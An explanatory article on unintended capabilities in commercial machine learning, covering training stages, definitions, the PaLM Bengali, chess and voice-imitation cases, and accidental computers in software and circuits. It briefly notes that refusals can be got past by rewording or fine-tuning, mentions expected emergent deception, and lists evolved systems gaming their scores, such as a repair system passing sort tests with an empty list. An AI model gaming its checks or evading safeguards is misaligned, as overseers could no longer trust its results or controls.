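# Unintended Capabilities in Commercial Machine Learning

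## How a commercial model is trained

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its *parameters*. Training is an automatic procedure that fits those numbers to data. Companies train models to sell something, such as a translation service or better-placed advertisements, and sometimes a finished model has an ability that nobody at the company set out to produce. Such unintended capabilities are possible because people choose the data and the measure of success, but the training procedure sets the parameters.

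Most commercial machine learning is fairly mundane. The usual arrangement for some common products looks like this:

| Product | Typical data | What training pushes the model to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Texts paired with human translations | Probability given to the human translator's next word |
| Autocomplete | Messages and documents | Probability given to the word the writer typed next |
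| Recommendation and ad ranking | Records of what users saw and clicked | Accuracy in predicting a click, purchase or viewing time |
| Pricing | Past prices and sales | Accuracy in predicting demand at a given price |
| Medical imaging | Scans with radiologists' findings | Agreement with the radiologists |
| Coding assistants | Source code, then programming tasks with automatic tests | Next-word prediction on code, later the share of tests passed |

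The last column lists *training objectives*, the quantities that training pushes models to improve. A training objective is usually a stand-in for what the company wants. For example, a shop that wants customers to come back might train its recommendation model only to predict clicks.

Many firms that train commercial models want only a product. A supplier of software for reading chest scans, for example, has no plan to build a general intelligence. The leading laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems competent across most intellectual tasks that people can do. As of late 2026, the breadth of their models is therefore intended, and the open question is mostly about particular abilities that the laboratories did not aim for.

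### What people write, and what they leave to training

A programmer who writes code to calculate delivery charges for an online shop might set the price at four euros for a parcel under two kilograms, plus one euro for each further kilogram. Somebody typed every figure in that code, so if the shop overcharges a customer, the programmer can find the line responsible and correct it.

A neural network, the type of model behind most current AI, starts as a mathematical function full of randomly chosen numbers, according to an explainer by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. Programmers write the network's simple overall structure and the algorithm that adjusts the numbers, but they never set the numbers by hand. Language models learn that apples grow on trees, for example, without anyone entering that fact. CSET borrows the phrase "discovered, not designed" to describe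 what a new model can do.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives much the same account as CSET of what programmers do and what training does. In his view, the various techniques used in modern AI mostly harness the results of one simpler and less interpretable process, which is training a predictor on a very large body of data (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). He writes that from a distance modern AI can still look like older software, with a separate technique for each capability. He has a reason to put prediction at the centre, because he is arguing that laboratories should compare models by their prediction error.

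### Data and size

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example from here on because European law requires the company to publish an outline of the training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion *tokens* of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The text includes material from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), OpenAI's own crawler, business partners, and users of products such as ChatGPT whose privacy settings allowed it.

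OpenAI chose the rest of the data more deliberately. It had earlier models write synthetic examples for subjects and tasks where real ones were scarce, and it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. The stated purposes of the synthetic data included coding and reasoning, so Astra's general skill at coding was intended. But with 10 trillion tokens to fill, the company used filters to remove duplicates and material it judged unsafe or poor, and included the rest without picking it item by item. The published outline gives only broad categories and size bands, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether OpenAI chose data for some narrower skill. This matters because the first of the three tests for an unintended capability is whether anyone targeted it.

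The company also chooses the size of the model, which can be measured by the number of parameters or by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Several laws set thresholds in terms of training compute. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of data. By that rule, a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs $6 \times 10^{12} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13}$, or about $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The largest real training runs probably passed $10^{26}$ operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) itself, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

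### Pretraining

*Pretraining* is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data. For a language model, the task is to predict the next token. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) explains that such a model assigns probabilities to text and writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

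Suppose that the training data contains the sentence "The parcel arrived late", and count each word as one token. At each point the model gives a probability to every word it knows, and only the probability of the word that really comes next counts. The *loss* is a number measuring how badly the model predicts, and lower is better. For language models it is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

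$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here are made-up probabilities for the same model early and late in training, leaving out the first word, which has nothing before it:

| Text so far | Next word | Early probability | −ln | Late probability | −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | parcel | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The parcel | arrived | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
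| The parcel arrived | late | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| **Average (the loss)** | | | **2.84** | | **2.07** |

Researchers often report the *perplexity*, which is $e^L$. Here it falls from about 17 to about 8, so late in training the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words.

To get from the early model to the late one, the training algorithm works out for each parameter $\theta$ whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then nudges the parameter in the direction that lowers it:

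$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Programmers choose the small number $\eta$, which sets the size of the nudge. The algorithm repeats the step across all the data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The formula contains nothing about grammar, parcels or the postal service. Any change to the parameters that raises the probability of the right words counts as an improvement, whatever the network computes internally. For example, the first layers of an image model may come to detect edges and simple shapes, although no programmer wrote an edge detector, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

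This stage produces a *base model*, which is not much use to a customer. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) compares two versions of a small model, Ministral-3-8B, on one prompt, from a person who feels overwhelmed with work and wants advice. It explains that the base version continues the text because nothing in its training marked the prompt as one side of a conversation.

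### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. To make an assistant, the company collects example requests with good answers and trains the base model to predict the answers. The objective is still prediction, but the company's main choice is now which examples to use. Companies also fine-tune models for narrow products. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists translation, customer service and health-care questions among the industrial uses. According to the book, pretraining a large commercial model may take months, while fine-tuning it for a new task typically takes minutes to hours.

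Fine-tuning is quick because the base model has already learned most of what it needs. Engineers often adjust only a small part of its parameters and try to preserve its general language ability. A company can therefore end up selling general capabilities it had no interest in. For example, a retailer's customer-service bot may still be able to write Python or discuss chemistry.

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn reward. The company supplies tasks and a way to score attempts, but does not have to supply worked answers. In one common form, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. When an answer is either right or wrong, as in mathematics or code, an automatic checker can score it instead.

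Van Duijn and colleagues describe a method for the second case that compares several attempts at the same task. If a model makes four attempts at a programming problem and one passes the tests, the checker gives that attempt +1 and each of the others −1, for an average of −0.5. The successful attempt is 1.5 above the average and the failures are 0.5 below it, so training makes attempts like the successful one more probable and attempts like the failures less probable. The checker scores only the result, regardless of how the model reached it or whether the programmers would have thought of that route.

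OpenAI trains its reasoning models, including Astra, by reinforcement learning. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that write out a long chain of thought before answering and learn through training to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. OpenAI sets the problems and rewards, and the models develop strategies through trial and error.

Researchers have not settled which stage of training contributes most to a finished model's abilities. Van Duijn and colleagues list as an open question whether knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, with the later stages only finding a good way to bring it out. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that recent gains had come increasingly from the later stages, and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. OpenAI has since published the pretraining loss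 of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The figures cover only one company's models on one kind of text, but they suggest that pretraining is still improving. They don't show which abilities have improved as the loss has fallen.

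### Testing: capability and propensity

Companies test a model during and after training. Anthropic, for example, saves snapshots along the way and keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

Such tests measure both capabilities and propensities, which are easy to confuse. A *capability* is something a system can do when suitably prompted or used, whether or not it tends to do it. A *propensity* is something the system tends to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, as the company's strongest model up to then in overall skill at cybersecurity tasks, including attacks. Its propensity to help attackers was about the same as that of other recent Claude models, since it refused testers' malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as they did.

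A refusal is poor evidence that a model lacks a skill, since different wording or a little more fine-tuning may get past it. Filters around a model can also cause refusals. Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 have identical parameters, but Fable, which is for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. If Fable declines a task that Mythos performs, the underlying model can still do it.

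### Internal use and release

Employees usually work with a new model before customers do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November announcement of the successor, says the model helped the company's engineers complete otherwise infeasible software migrations before release. The successor's training seems to follow the familiar pattern, since *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of its system card, found no meaningful change in the training section.

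A model can pose risks even when it is only used internally. While Astra was still in-house, OpenAI concluded that it might reach "Critical" on the company's own risk scale. A model at that level, given the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work that did not yet comply. It also required Astra to pass alignment tests, which check for unwanted behaviour, before employees could use it. Access was restricted at first, and then OpenAI made the model widely available inside the company as a coding agent.

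Release also came in steps. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised access first to a limited number of organisations, and within days to paying ChatGPT users and to developers. Customers get a system built around the model, with a chat window, filters, web access and other tools, each of which can add to or limit what the model does in practice. Some developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download them and fine-tune the models further on data and rewards that the original company never chose.

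## What counts as an unintended capability

When people call a model's ability "unintended", they may mean that nobody aimed for it, that nobody expected it, or that nobody knew about it. These are different properties:

- An ability is *untargeted* if the developer chose no data, objective or reward in order to produce it.
- It is *unforeseen* if the developer did not predict it, at the level reached, before training.
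- It is *unnoticed* if the developer did not know of it when it released the system.

Suppose a small company trains and sells a model for translating between English and German. Here are some abilities the model might turn out to have:

| Ability | Untargeted | Unforeseen | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It translates contracts, and the company bought translated contracts for that purpose | No | No | No |
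| It translates poems far better than the engineers predicted when they added poetry to the data | No | Yes | No |
| It translates Luxembourgish. The company added text for this and expected it to work, but a faulty test convinced everyone that it had failed | No | No | Yes |
| It corrects German spelling, as the company's earlier models did, though nobody trained it to | Yes | No | No |
| It can tell which of the company's translators wrote a text, as testers discover a week before launch | Yes | Yes | No |
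| It plays passable chess, as a customer discovers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

From here on, *unintended* means untargeted. The other two properties depend on what the developer believed at a given time. Companies rarely record what they expect a model to be able to do, and an unnoticed ability becomes a known one once somebody runs the right test, even though the model hasn't changed. Whether an ability was targeted depends on how the company trained the model, which later discoveries can't change.

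The other properties still matter. An unnoticed ability is often the more urgent problem, because nobody has guarded against it. But developers can know about an ability they didn't intend, so it helps to have separate words for "unintended" and "unnoticed".

### Emergence, bugs and bad propensities

Researchers often call surprising abilities *emergent*, but they use the word in several ways. The best-known definition comes from Jason Wei and colleagues, who in 2022 called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), which Wei wrote with Rishi Bommasani, gives arithmetic as one example and prompting models to write out intermediate steps as another. This prompting made models worse at school maths problems until training compute reached about $10^{22}$ operations, and much better from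 there.

Researchers dispute whether such jumps are as sudden as they look, but either way the definition is based only on comparing models of different sizes. If a laboratory adds a million worked sums to its data and only its largest model learns to add, addition is emergent in Wei's sense but also intended. The spelling correction in the table could be present in the smallest model and still be unintended.

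The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt uses a broader sense in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*. He uses "More Is Different" to describe qualitative changes that come from varying a quantity, as ice melts when the temperature rises. The quantity can be training length or model size, and the change need not be an ability, since he also expected deception to emerge. He named hacking as a risky ability that might appear, so the hacking skill of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was foreseeable in general terms, whether or not Anthropic targeted it.

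Steinhardt was responding to a 2021 report by Bommasani and colleagues, who defined emergent behaviour as "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". That is closer to "untargeted" but far too broad, because training induces nearly everything a neural network does, including the skills the company paid for.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, sort the claims about language models into three kinds:

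- an ability improves sharply as the model or its data grows;
- a model has an ability that nobody specifically trained it to have;
- a model trained only to predict text has formed an internal model of the world.

Saying that nobody trained for an ability is nearly the same as saying that it is untargeted. Krakauer and his co-authors think such claims, like claims about sharp improvement, rest on assumptions that no one has conclusively verified. These assumptions are that the ability is new and general, does not come from memorised examples or shortcuts, is absent in simpler models, and is unexpected given the training data and the model's size.

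Their own standard is stricter, and it concerns what happens inside the network. An engineer can predict how water flows from its pressure and mass without tracking any molecules. In the same way, they would call an ability emergent only if researchers can find a simpler level of description inside the model that explains the behaviour without following every parameter. They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

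- *Scaling*: adding more of the same components produces a new internal organisation.
- *Criticality*: the system changes rapidly or abruptly, and the new organisation calls for a new description.
- *Compression*: the model forms compressed representations and uses them to work better.
- *Novel bases*: the model finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- *Generalisation*: what the model learned on one task helps it with different ones.

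Test scores alone can't meet this standard. Even OthelloGPT, a favourite example, is an uncertain case. Researchers trained this small model only on legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. Others who examined the model found something more like a large collection of rules of thumb.

An ability can fail all five conditions and still be unintended. If a customer-service bot can recite a recipe for explosives because it memorised a web page, the ability is not emergent in this sense, but nobody targeted it and a customer could use it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) disagrees with Krakauer and his co-authors and regards the abilities of neural networks as genuinely emergent, because they belong to the whole network rather than to any one neuron or layer. One of Havlík's examples is a network that learns to recognise cats from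 pictures of cats, so on his account, too, an ability can be emergent even when people trained for it.

An unintended capability also differs from a *bug*, which is a program's failure to do what its makers meant it to do. The translation model that plays chess may have no bug, since it still translates correctly. A *bad propensity* is an unwanted tendency, such as flattering customers. A good writing assistant can flatter customers using only the skills it was meant to have, so a bad propensity does not require an unintended capability. Conversely, a model may have an unintended capability that it displays only when someone asks.

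### The Bengali claim

On 16 April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* told viewers that a Google AI program had adapted on its own to Bengali, a language "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google vice-president, said on air that after very little prompting it could translate "all of Bengali", according to the quotations in Virtualization Review's *'Emergent Abilities'*. The broadcaster, CBS, told The Daily Beast that the program was PaLM, Google's large language model at the time.

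According to BuzzFeed News, Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's paper on PaLM listed Bengali in the training data. Bengali made up 0.026% of the data. PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, so if the share refers to tokens, about 200 million of them were Bengali, enough to fill a thousand books or more.

A Google spokesperson replied that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Google claimed that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, and that nobody had trained it to translate or answer questions. But its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had gone further at a 2022 conference, saying that PaLM had never seen parallel sentences in Bengali and English.

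In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched PaLM's training data to find out where its translation ability came from. They used software to label the language of each word and pulled out passages that mixed English with any of 44 other languages, including Bengali. They turned each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers representing its meaning) and paired English sentences with sentences in the other language that had similar vectors.

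This turned up more than 30 million translated pairs. Only 0.34% of passages contained any, but there were over a million pairs for common languages such as French and at least thousands for every language the researchers studied. Pichai's statement was therefore almost certainly wrong. The matching software makes mistakes, probably more in less common languages, but the French pairs, at least, were good. A translation system trained from scratch on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. A system trained on the same number of standard pairs scored 38.1.

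To find out whether the stray translations mattered, the team trained two smaller versions of PaLM with and without them, replacing them with other bilingual text. These are the BLEU scores for translating into English, with five examples in the prompt:

| Model size | Languages | With translations | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Most common | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion parameters | Most common | 30.4 | 27.4 |
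| 1 billion parameters | Less common, including Bengali | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 8 billion parameters | Less common, including Bengali | 6.6 | 5.0 |

Translations made up only 0.5% of the training examples, so a loss of 5.9 points in the smaller model is a large effect. The larger model lost about half that. The experiment is much less informative about Bengali, because the small models could already barely translate the less common languages. The full PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, averaged 35.4 on those languages, but no one knows how much of that score came from stray translations.

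The television segment treated understanding Bengali and translating it as one ability. Google trained PaLM on text in many languages, so it is hard to call a basic grasp of Bengali untargeted. Translating Bengali does look untargeted, even though PaLM had seen translated sentences in training, because they came in by accident with the web pages, books and conversations.

Google had noticed the ability, because Pichai had demonstrated PaLM's Bengali on stage. It can't have been a complete surprise, since an earlier language model, GPT-3, could already translate in 2020. But Google's researchers had underestimated how well PaLM could translate. When Briakou and colleagues used each language's own name in the prompt ("Français" instead of "French"), PaLM's average score for translating out of English without examples rose from 31 to 45 on another 100-point scale.

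### The chess player

OpenAI released a text-completion model called GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on 18 September 2023, and by that evening users had found that it could play chess. Slatton (2023), who had earlier failed to get GPT-4 to play a decent game, estimated the new model's rating at about 1800 Elo, roughly the level of a strong club player.

In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) describes a simple method in which the user types the moves so far in standard notation and the model predicts what comes next. Over at least a few thousand moves, Carlini never saw an illegal one, even in positions that had never occurred online. The model seemed to imitate chess games more than play to win. When he made it play against the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, it replied with the same terrible move. It also did only half as well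 on a position when the moves leading to it were legal but absurd.

Carlini thought people should be very surprised that the model could play chess, since OpenAI had designed it to write English. He guessed that most games posted online are good, so predicting the next move is close to playing a good move. If that explanation were complete, chess would be an unintended capability.

Three months later OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper on how weak models can supervise stronger ones. According to an appendix, GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, but only those with players rated 1800 or higher. OpenAI probably filtered the games by rating because it wanted GPT-4 to play chess well, although a general habit of keeping only high-quality data might also explain the filter.

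The disclosure is about GPT-4, so extending it to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is an inference. A forum post, *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess*, offers some support. When two other OpenAI models wrote documents from a blank start, 4% of the documents from one and 1% from the other were chess games. Chess records are short, so their share of the training tokens was probably lower, and OpenAI might have added them in fine-tuning. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, also suspected that the selected games explained the model's chess ability, because no other company's language models had shown any talent for chess by then.

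GPT-4 itself seemed bad at chess. Carlini found that it couldn't finish a game without making a few illegal moves. Willison reports that the blogger Dynomight thinks models play much worse when the game is presented as a chat. Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as the older completion model by giving it three worked examples and asking it to repeat all the earlier moves before choosing one. A company can apparently target an ability, succeed, and then sell a product in which hardly anyone can find that ability, as with the Luxembourgish in the table.

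OpenAI therefore probably targeted chess ability, although in September 2023 it had seemed accidental. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI foresaw how well the model would play, or knew before its users did.

### The borrowed voice

GPT-4o takes in speech and produces speech directly. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in rare cases during testing, the model answered in an imitation of the user's voice. The Decoder describes one instance in which it shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice like the user's.

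The model's training partly explains its eerie imitation of a user's voice. OpenAI put a sample of an approved voice in the instructions that come before a conversation, and trained the model to answer in that voice. This rewards copying a voice from a recording the model has just received, and the user's speech is also such a recording. OpenAI used only a few preset voices for this, so the ability to copy a stranger's voice presumably also comes partly from the wide range of audio in pretraining.

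The capability was thus partly targeted. Nobody wanted the model to copy the wrong person's voice without being asked, but that behavior is a propensity, and also a bug in the ordinary sense. The capability had been noticed, and OpenAI already knew the dangers of voice cloning from an earlier system called Voice Engine.

OpenAI's remedy includes a separate program that checks the output and cuts it off if the voice doesn't match the approved one. In the company's internal tests, the program caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4% of its alarms in English were false. Like Fable's safeguards, it leaves the underlying ability in place.

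### What outsiders can tell

Outsiders seldom know enough about a model's data and rewards to tell whether somebody targeted an ability. Carlini tested the chess model fairly carefully, but he could not have learned from its play that OpenAI filtered chess games by rating. Outsiders can sample from a model and guess at its data, but as the 4% figure shows, their guesses have wide margins of error.

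A developer may not know whether an ability was unintended. Pichai was wrong about his company's data, and Mitchell accused Google of choosing to remain ignorant of what was in it, according to AIwire (2023). Companies also benefit when an ability seems mysterious. Mitchell told her followers that belief in "magic" properties served Google's publicity, and Emily Bender, a University of Washington professor, warned in BuzzFeed News against letting companies shift accountability on to AI systems. A developer's statement that an ability was unintended is much stronger evidence if it comes with details of the data, the filters and the rewards. Without those details, the entry under "untargeted" should often be "unknown".

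### When a company wants everything

One could object that "intended" is too vague to be useful here. OpenAI and Anthropic want models that are good at nearly everything, so in a sense they intend every useful ability that turns up. Havlík makes a related point when he calls the creation of neural networks "a targeted effort" and not an accident. But if we describe abilities finely enough, almost all of them are unintended. For example, nobody at Google chose data to teach PaLM to translate a Bengali sentence about a late parcel.

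The definition concerns particular choices of data, objective and reward, not a company's general ambitions. A practical test is whether the company would have made the same choices if it had not cared about the ability. Google would presumably have collected the same web pages even if it had no interest in translation. A company that did not care about chess would have had little reason to sort games by the players' ratings. If engineers try several mixtures of data and keep the one that scores best on a hacking test, they have targeted hacking, even if every document came from an ordinary web crawl.

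The test can fail when a company has several good reasons for buying the same data. It would have bought the data even if any one of them were missing, so its stated purposes should count as well. A sensible level of detail for describing an ability is the one at which somebody would test for it or decide whether to release it, such as "translates Bengali into English" or "finds and exploits unknown flaws in software".

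Skills closely related to the one a company targeted are still hard to classify. A company that trains a model heavily on writing and repairing code has plainly targeted coding. Repairing a flaw involves finding it, and a person who can find flaws has some of the skill needed to exploit them. Whether the company also targeted hacking depends on which tasks it rewarded, and reasonable people could disagree even with the full training records.

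## Unintended capabilities in software and circuits

Engineers built systems with unintended capabilities long before modern machine learning, even when people had written every rule. Ordinary software has no training data or reward, so here *untargeted* means that nobody included a feature to produce the ability. The clearest cases are parts of larger systems that turned out to be general-purpose computers.

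### The language inside C++

A *Turing machine* is a very simple imaginary computer. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a table of rules. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine which rule applies. These rules erase a row of a's:

| State | Symbol under the head | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
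| 1 | a | Erase it | 2 |
| 2 | Blank | Move one square right | 1 |
| 1 | Blank | None | Stop |

The machine erases a letter, moves right and repeats. Given the tape "aaa", it stops after seven steps. With a longer table, a Turing machine can do any calculation a modern computer can, though far more slowly. A system is *Turing-complete* if someone can set it up to imitate any Turing machine, assuming it never runs out of memory or time.

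Most programming languages, including C++, are Turing-complete on purpose. But C++ *templates* form a second language that nobody planned. A template is a pattern that the compiler, the program that translates source code for the processor, uses to generate code. A programmer can write one template for a sorted list, and the compiler will produce separate versions for numbers, names and dates.

In 1994 Erwin Unruh of Siemens showed the C++ standards committee a program that did not compile, as Modernes C++'s *Template Metaprogramming* recounts. While trying to fill in the program's templates, the compiler calculated the prime numbers up to a limit the programmer could choose and printed them in its error messages.

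Programmers came to believe that templates could compute anything, and Veldhuizen's *C++ Templates are Turing Complete* sketched a proof. He showed how to translate any Turing machine into templates, using the letter-erasing machine above as his example. Each state and symbol becomes an empty data type, and the tape becomes a chain of nested pairs of types. Each rule becomes a special version of a template that the compiler uses only for one combination of state and symbol. Another template represents the whole machine at a given moment. To fill it in, the compiler must first fill in the same template for the next moment, so it works through the entire calculation. Veldhuizen left out a definition for the final state so that the compiler would stop with an error message listing every step.

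He called this a sketch because C++ had no formal definition of how templates behave. The result also assumes a compiler with no limits. The standards committee let compilers refuse templates nested too deeply, and recommended that they support at least 17 levels. (A C++ reference page, *Template Metaprogramming*, now gives the recommended minimum as 1,024.) But a depth limit does little to limit the compiler's work. Veldhuizen wrote a program of about a dozen lines that stays within 17 levels and still makes the compiler generate $5^{17}$, or about 763 billion, templates.

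Templates were meant for writing general-purpose code. In *C++ Templates as Partial Evaluation*, Veldhuizen attributes the awkward syntax of template programs to the technique's accidental origin. Programmers still used the technique, particularly in scientific computing, where it let them write convenient libraries that ran fast. In later versions of C++, the committee added features designed for calculation during compiling, which the language had first supported by accident.

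### Computing with errors

A stranger example comes from the error handling in Intel's 32-bit processors. A program refers to memory by virtual addresses, which the processor translates using tables. If a table has no valid entry for an address, the processor raises a *page fault*: it interrupts the program, saves some information and jumps to a routine that handles the problem. If that routine's address is invalid too, the processor raises another fault.

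In *The Page-Fault Weird Machine* (2013), Bangert, Bratus and colleagues set up the tables so that the processor went from fault to fault without completing a single instruction. Handling each fault lowers a number by one step and stores the result, but if the number is already zero, a different kind of fault occurs and leads to a different table entry. This amounts to a single operation that subtracts one from a number and branches if the number was already zero.

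That single operation is enough for Turing completeness. To subtract 3 from 8, for instance, the processor can repeatedly take one from each number until the 3 reaches 0, which leaves 5. Longer sequences can do any other calculation. The team demonstrated this with the Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, using 31 of these operations per cell. They needed ordinary instructions only to display the results.

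Bangert and colleagues used only documented features of the processor, and they describe their work as neither a vulnerability nor an exploit. But security analyses often assume that a processor computes only by executing instructions, and here it computed without executing any. The team could not study the effect with software that imitates processors, because none that they tried reproduced all of the hardware behaviour involved. The researchers think this is because developers mostly check such software against popular operating systems rather than against the hardware's specification.

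Templates and page faults have little in common except the three things that make up a Turing machine: some memory, a way to change its contents depending on what is already there, and a way to repeat the process. Designers add these features for ordinary reasons, since a template needs special cases and an error handler has to save information and decide what to do next. Once a system has all three, keeping it from being a computer takes deliberate effort. *What are Weird Machines?*, a reading list hosted by Dartmouth College, includes a 2012 paper by Marco Chiesa and colleagues on building Turing machines from internet router settings.

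### Weird machines

Security researchers call such accidental computers *weird machines*, a term that dates from a 2009 talk. Hackers had long treated breaking into software as a kind of programming. In *Exploit Programming* (2011), Bratus, Locasto and colleagues argued that theorists of computation should study what hackers had found.

Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* formally defines a weird machine. Developers intend a machine with certain states, such as "waiting for a password", and certain moves between them. Their program imitates this machine on a real computer, whose memory can be in far more states than they intended. If a bug or a hardware fault puts the computer into a state with no counterpart in the intended machine, the program usually keeps running and applies its normal steps to data they weren't designed to handle. Whoever supplies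 the input then controls a new machine, the weird machine, in which each input acts as an instruction.

Dullien uses the term more narrowly than Bangert and colleagues, who applied it to a processor that always behaved as documented. He also thinks Turing completeness is a poor measure of danger, because an attacker wants to break a particular security rule, and a very weak computer may be enough for that.

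Dullien's main example is a small server that stores secrets and returns each one only in exchange for its password. He wrote two versions with the same intended behaviour, and imagined an attacker who can flip any single bit in most of the computer's memory. In the version that keeps its data in linked lists, which are faster to manage, the attacker can obtain another user's secret. For the version that uses a plain table, he proved that flipping a bit gives the attacker no significant advantage. In ordinary testing, the two servers would have differed only in speed. According to Dullien, even security experts routinely misjudge which flaws an attacker can use.

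### Circuits nobody drew

In the cases so far, people designed the system and someone else found a use for it. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, set out to produce a circuit without a human designer. He used a chip made of small logic cells that an engineer can rewire by loading a string of bits. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes his search for a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using a 10 × 10 block of cells in one corner of the chip.

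This is easy with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of a tone lasts roughly 100,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible. He began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string into the real chip, played it the tones and scored it on how much its average output voltage differed between them. The computer then created the next 50 strings by keeping the best one and producing the rest by combining and randomly altering high scorers. After two to three weeks and about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did the task perfectly.

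To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed as many as he could at constant values without harming the circuit's performance. This left 32 of the 100. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when they were fixed, and fixing one of them degraded it severely. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The chip's designers had meant its transistors to switch cleanly between on and off, but the circuit used them in ways that a digital designer would have to avoid.

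Retellings have somewhat exaggerated how sensitive the circuit was to its conditions. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and depended on quirks of one particular chip. Thompson reports that it worked over the whole 10-degree range of temperatures during the experiment. When he loaded it into a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and another circuit from the final generation came within 0.1% of a perfect score in that region.

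Thompson targeted the ability to tell the tones apart, so only the method was unintended for him. The chip's manufacturer had built the chip for digital logic and had not targeted the ability.

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell report a similar experiment with a more surprising result. The aim was to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal. Layzell used ten transistors and no capacitors, which normally provide the timing. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so to give evolution a starting point, he also rewarded strong output, even noise.

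Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently picked up and amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, which were steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to score well. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. These circuits were crude receivers at best, but nobody had asked for a receiver or given the system any information about radio waves. The researchers discovered the problem by looking at the output on an oscilloscope, because it did not show up in the scores.

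### What gets into the collections

Lehman and colleagues collected many more such stories from *digital evolution*, in which programs copy, vary and compete inside a computer. They sorted them into four groups:

| Kind of surprise | Example |
|---|---|
| The score did not capture the goal | A system for repairing software made a faulty sorting program return an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted |
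| The process exploited a bug | A program for five-in-a-row on an unlimited board won by playing absurdly distant moves, which made its opponents run out of memory and crash |
| The solution was valid but unexpected | Told to move without its feet touching the ground, a simulated six-legged robot walked on its elbows |
| The result resembled biology | Self-copying programs turned into parasites that used their neighbours' copying code |

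Many of these examples do not show unintended capabilities. Returning an empty list, for example, takes no new skill. The parasites are a better example because their ability to use other programs' code was new and nobody had selected for it.

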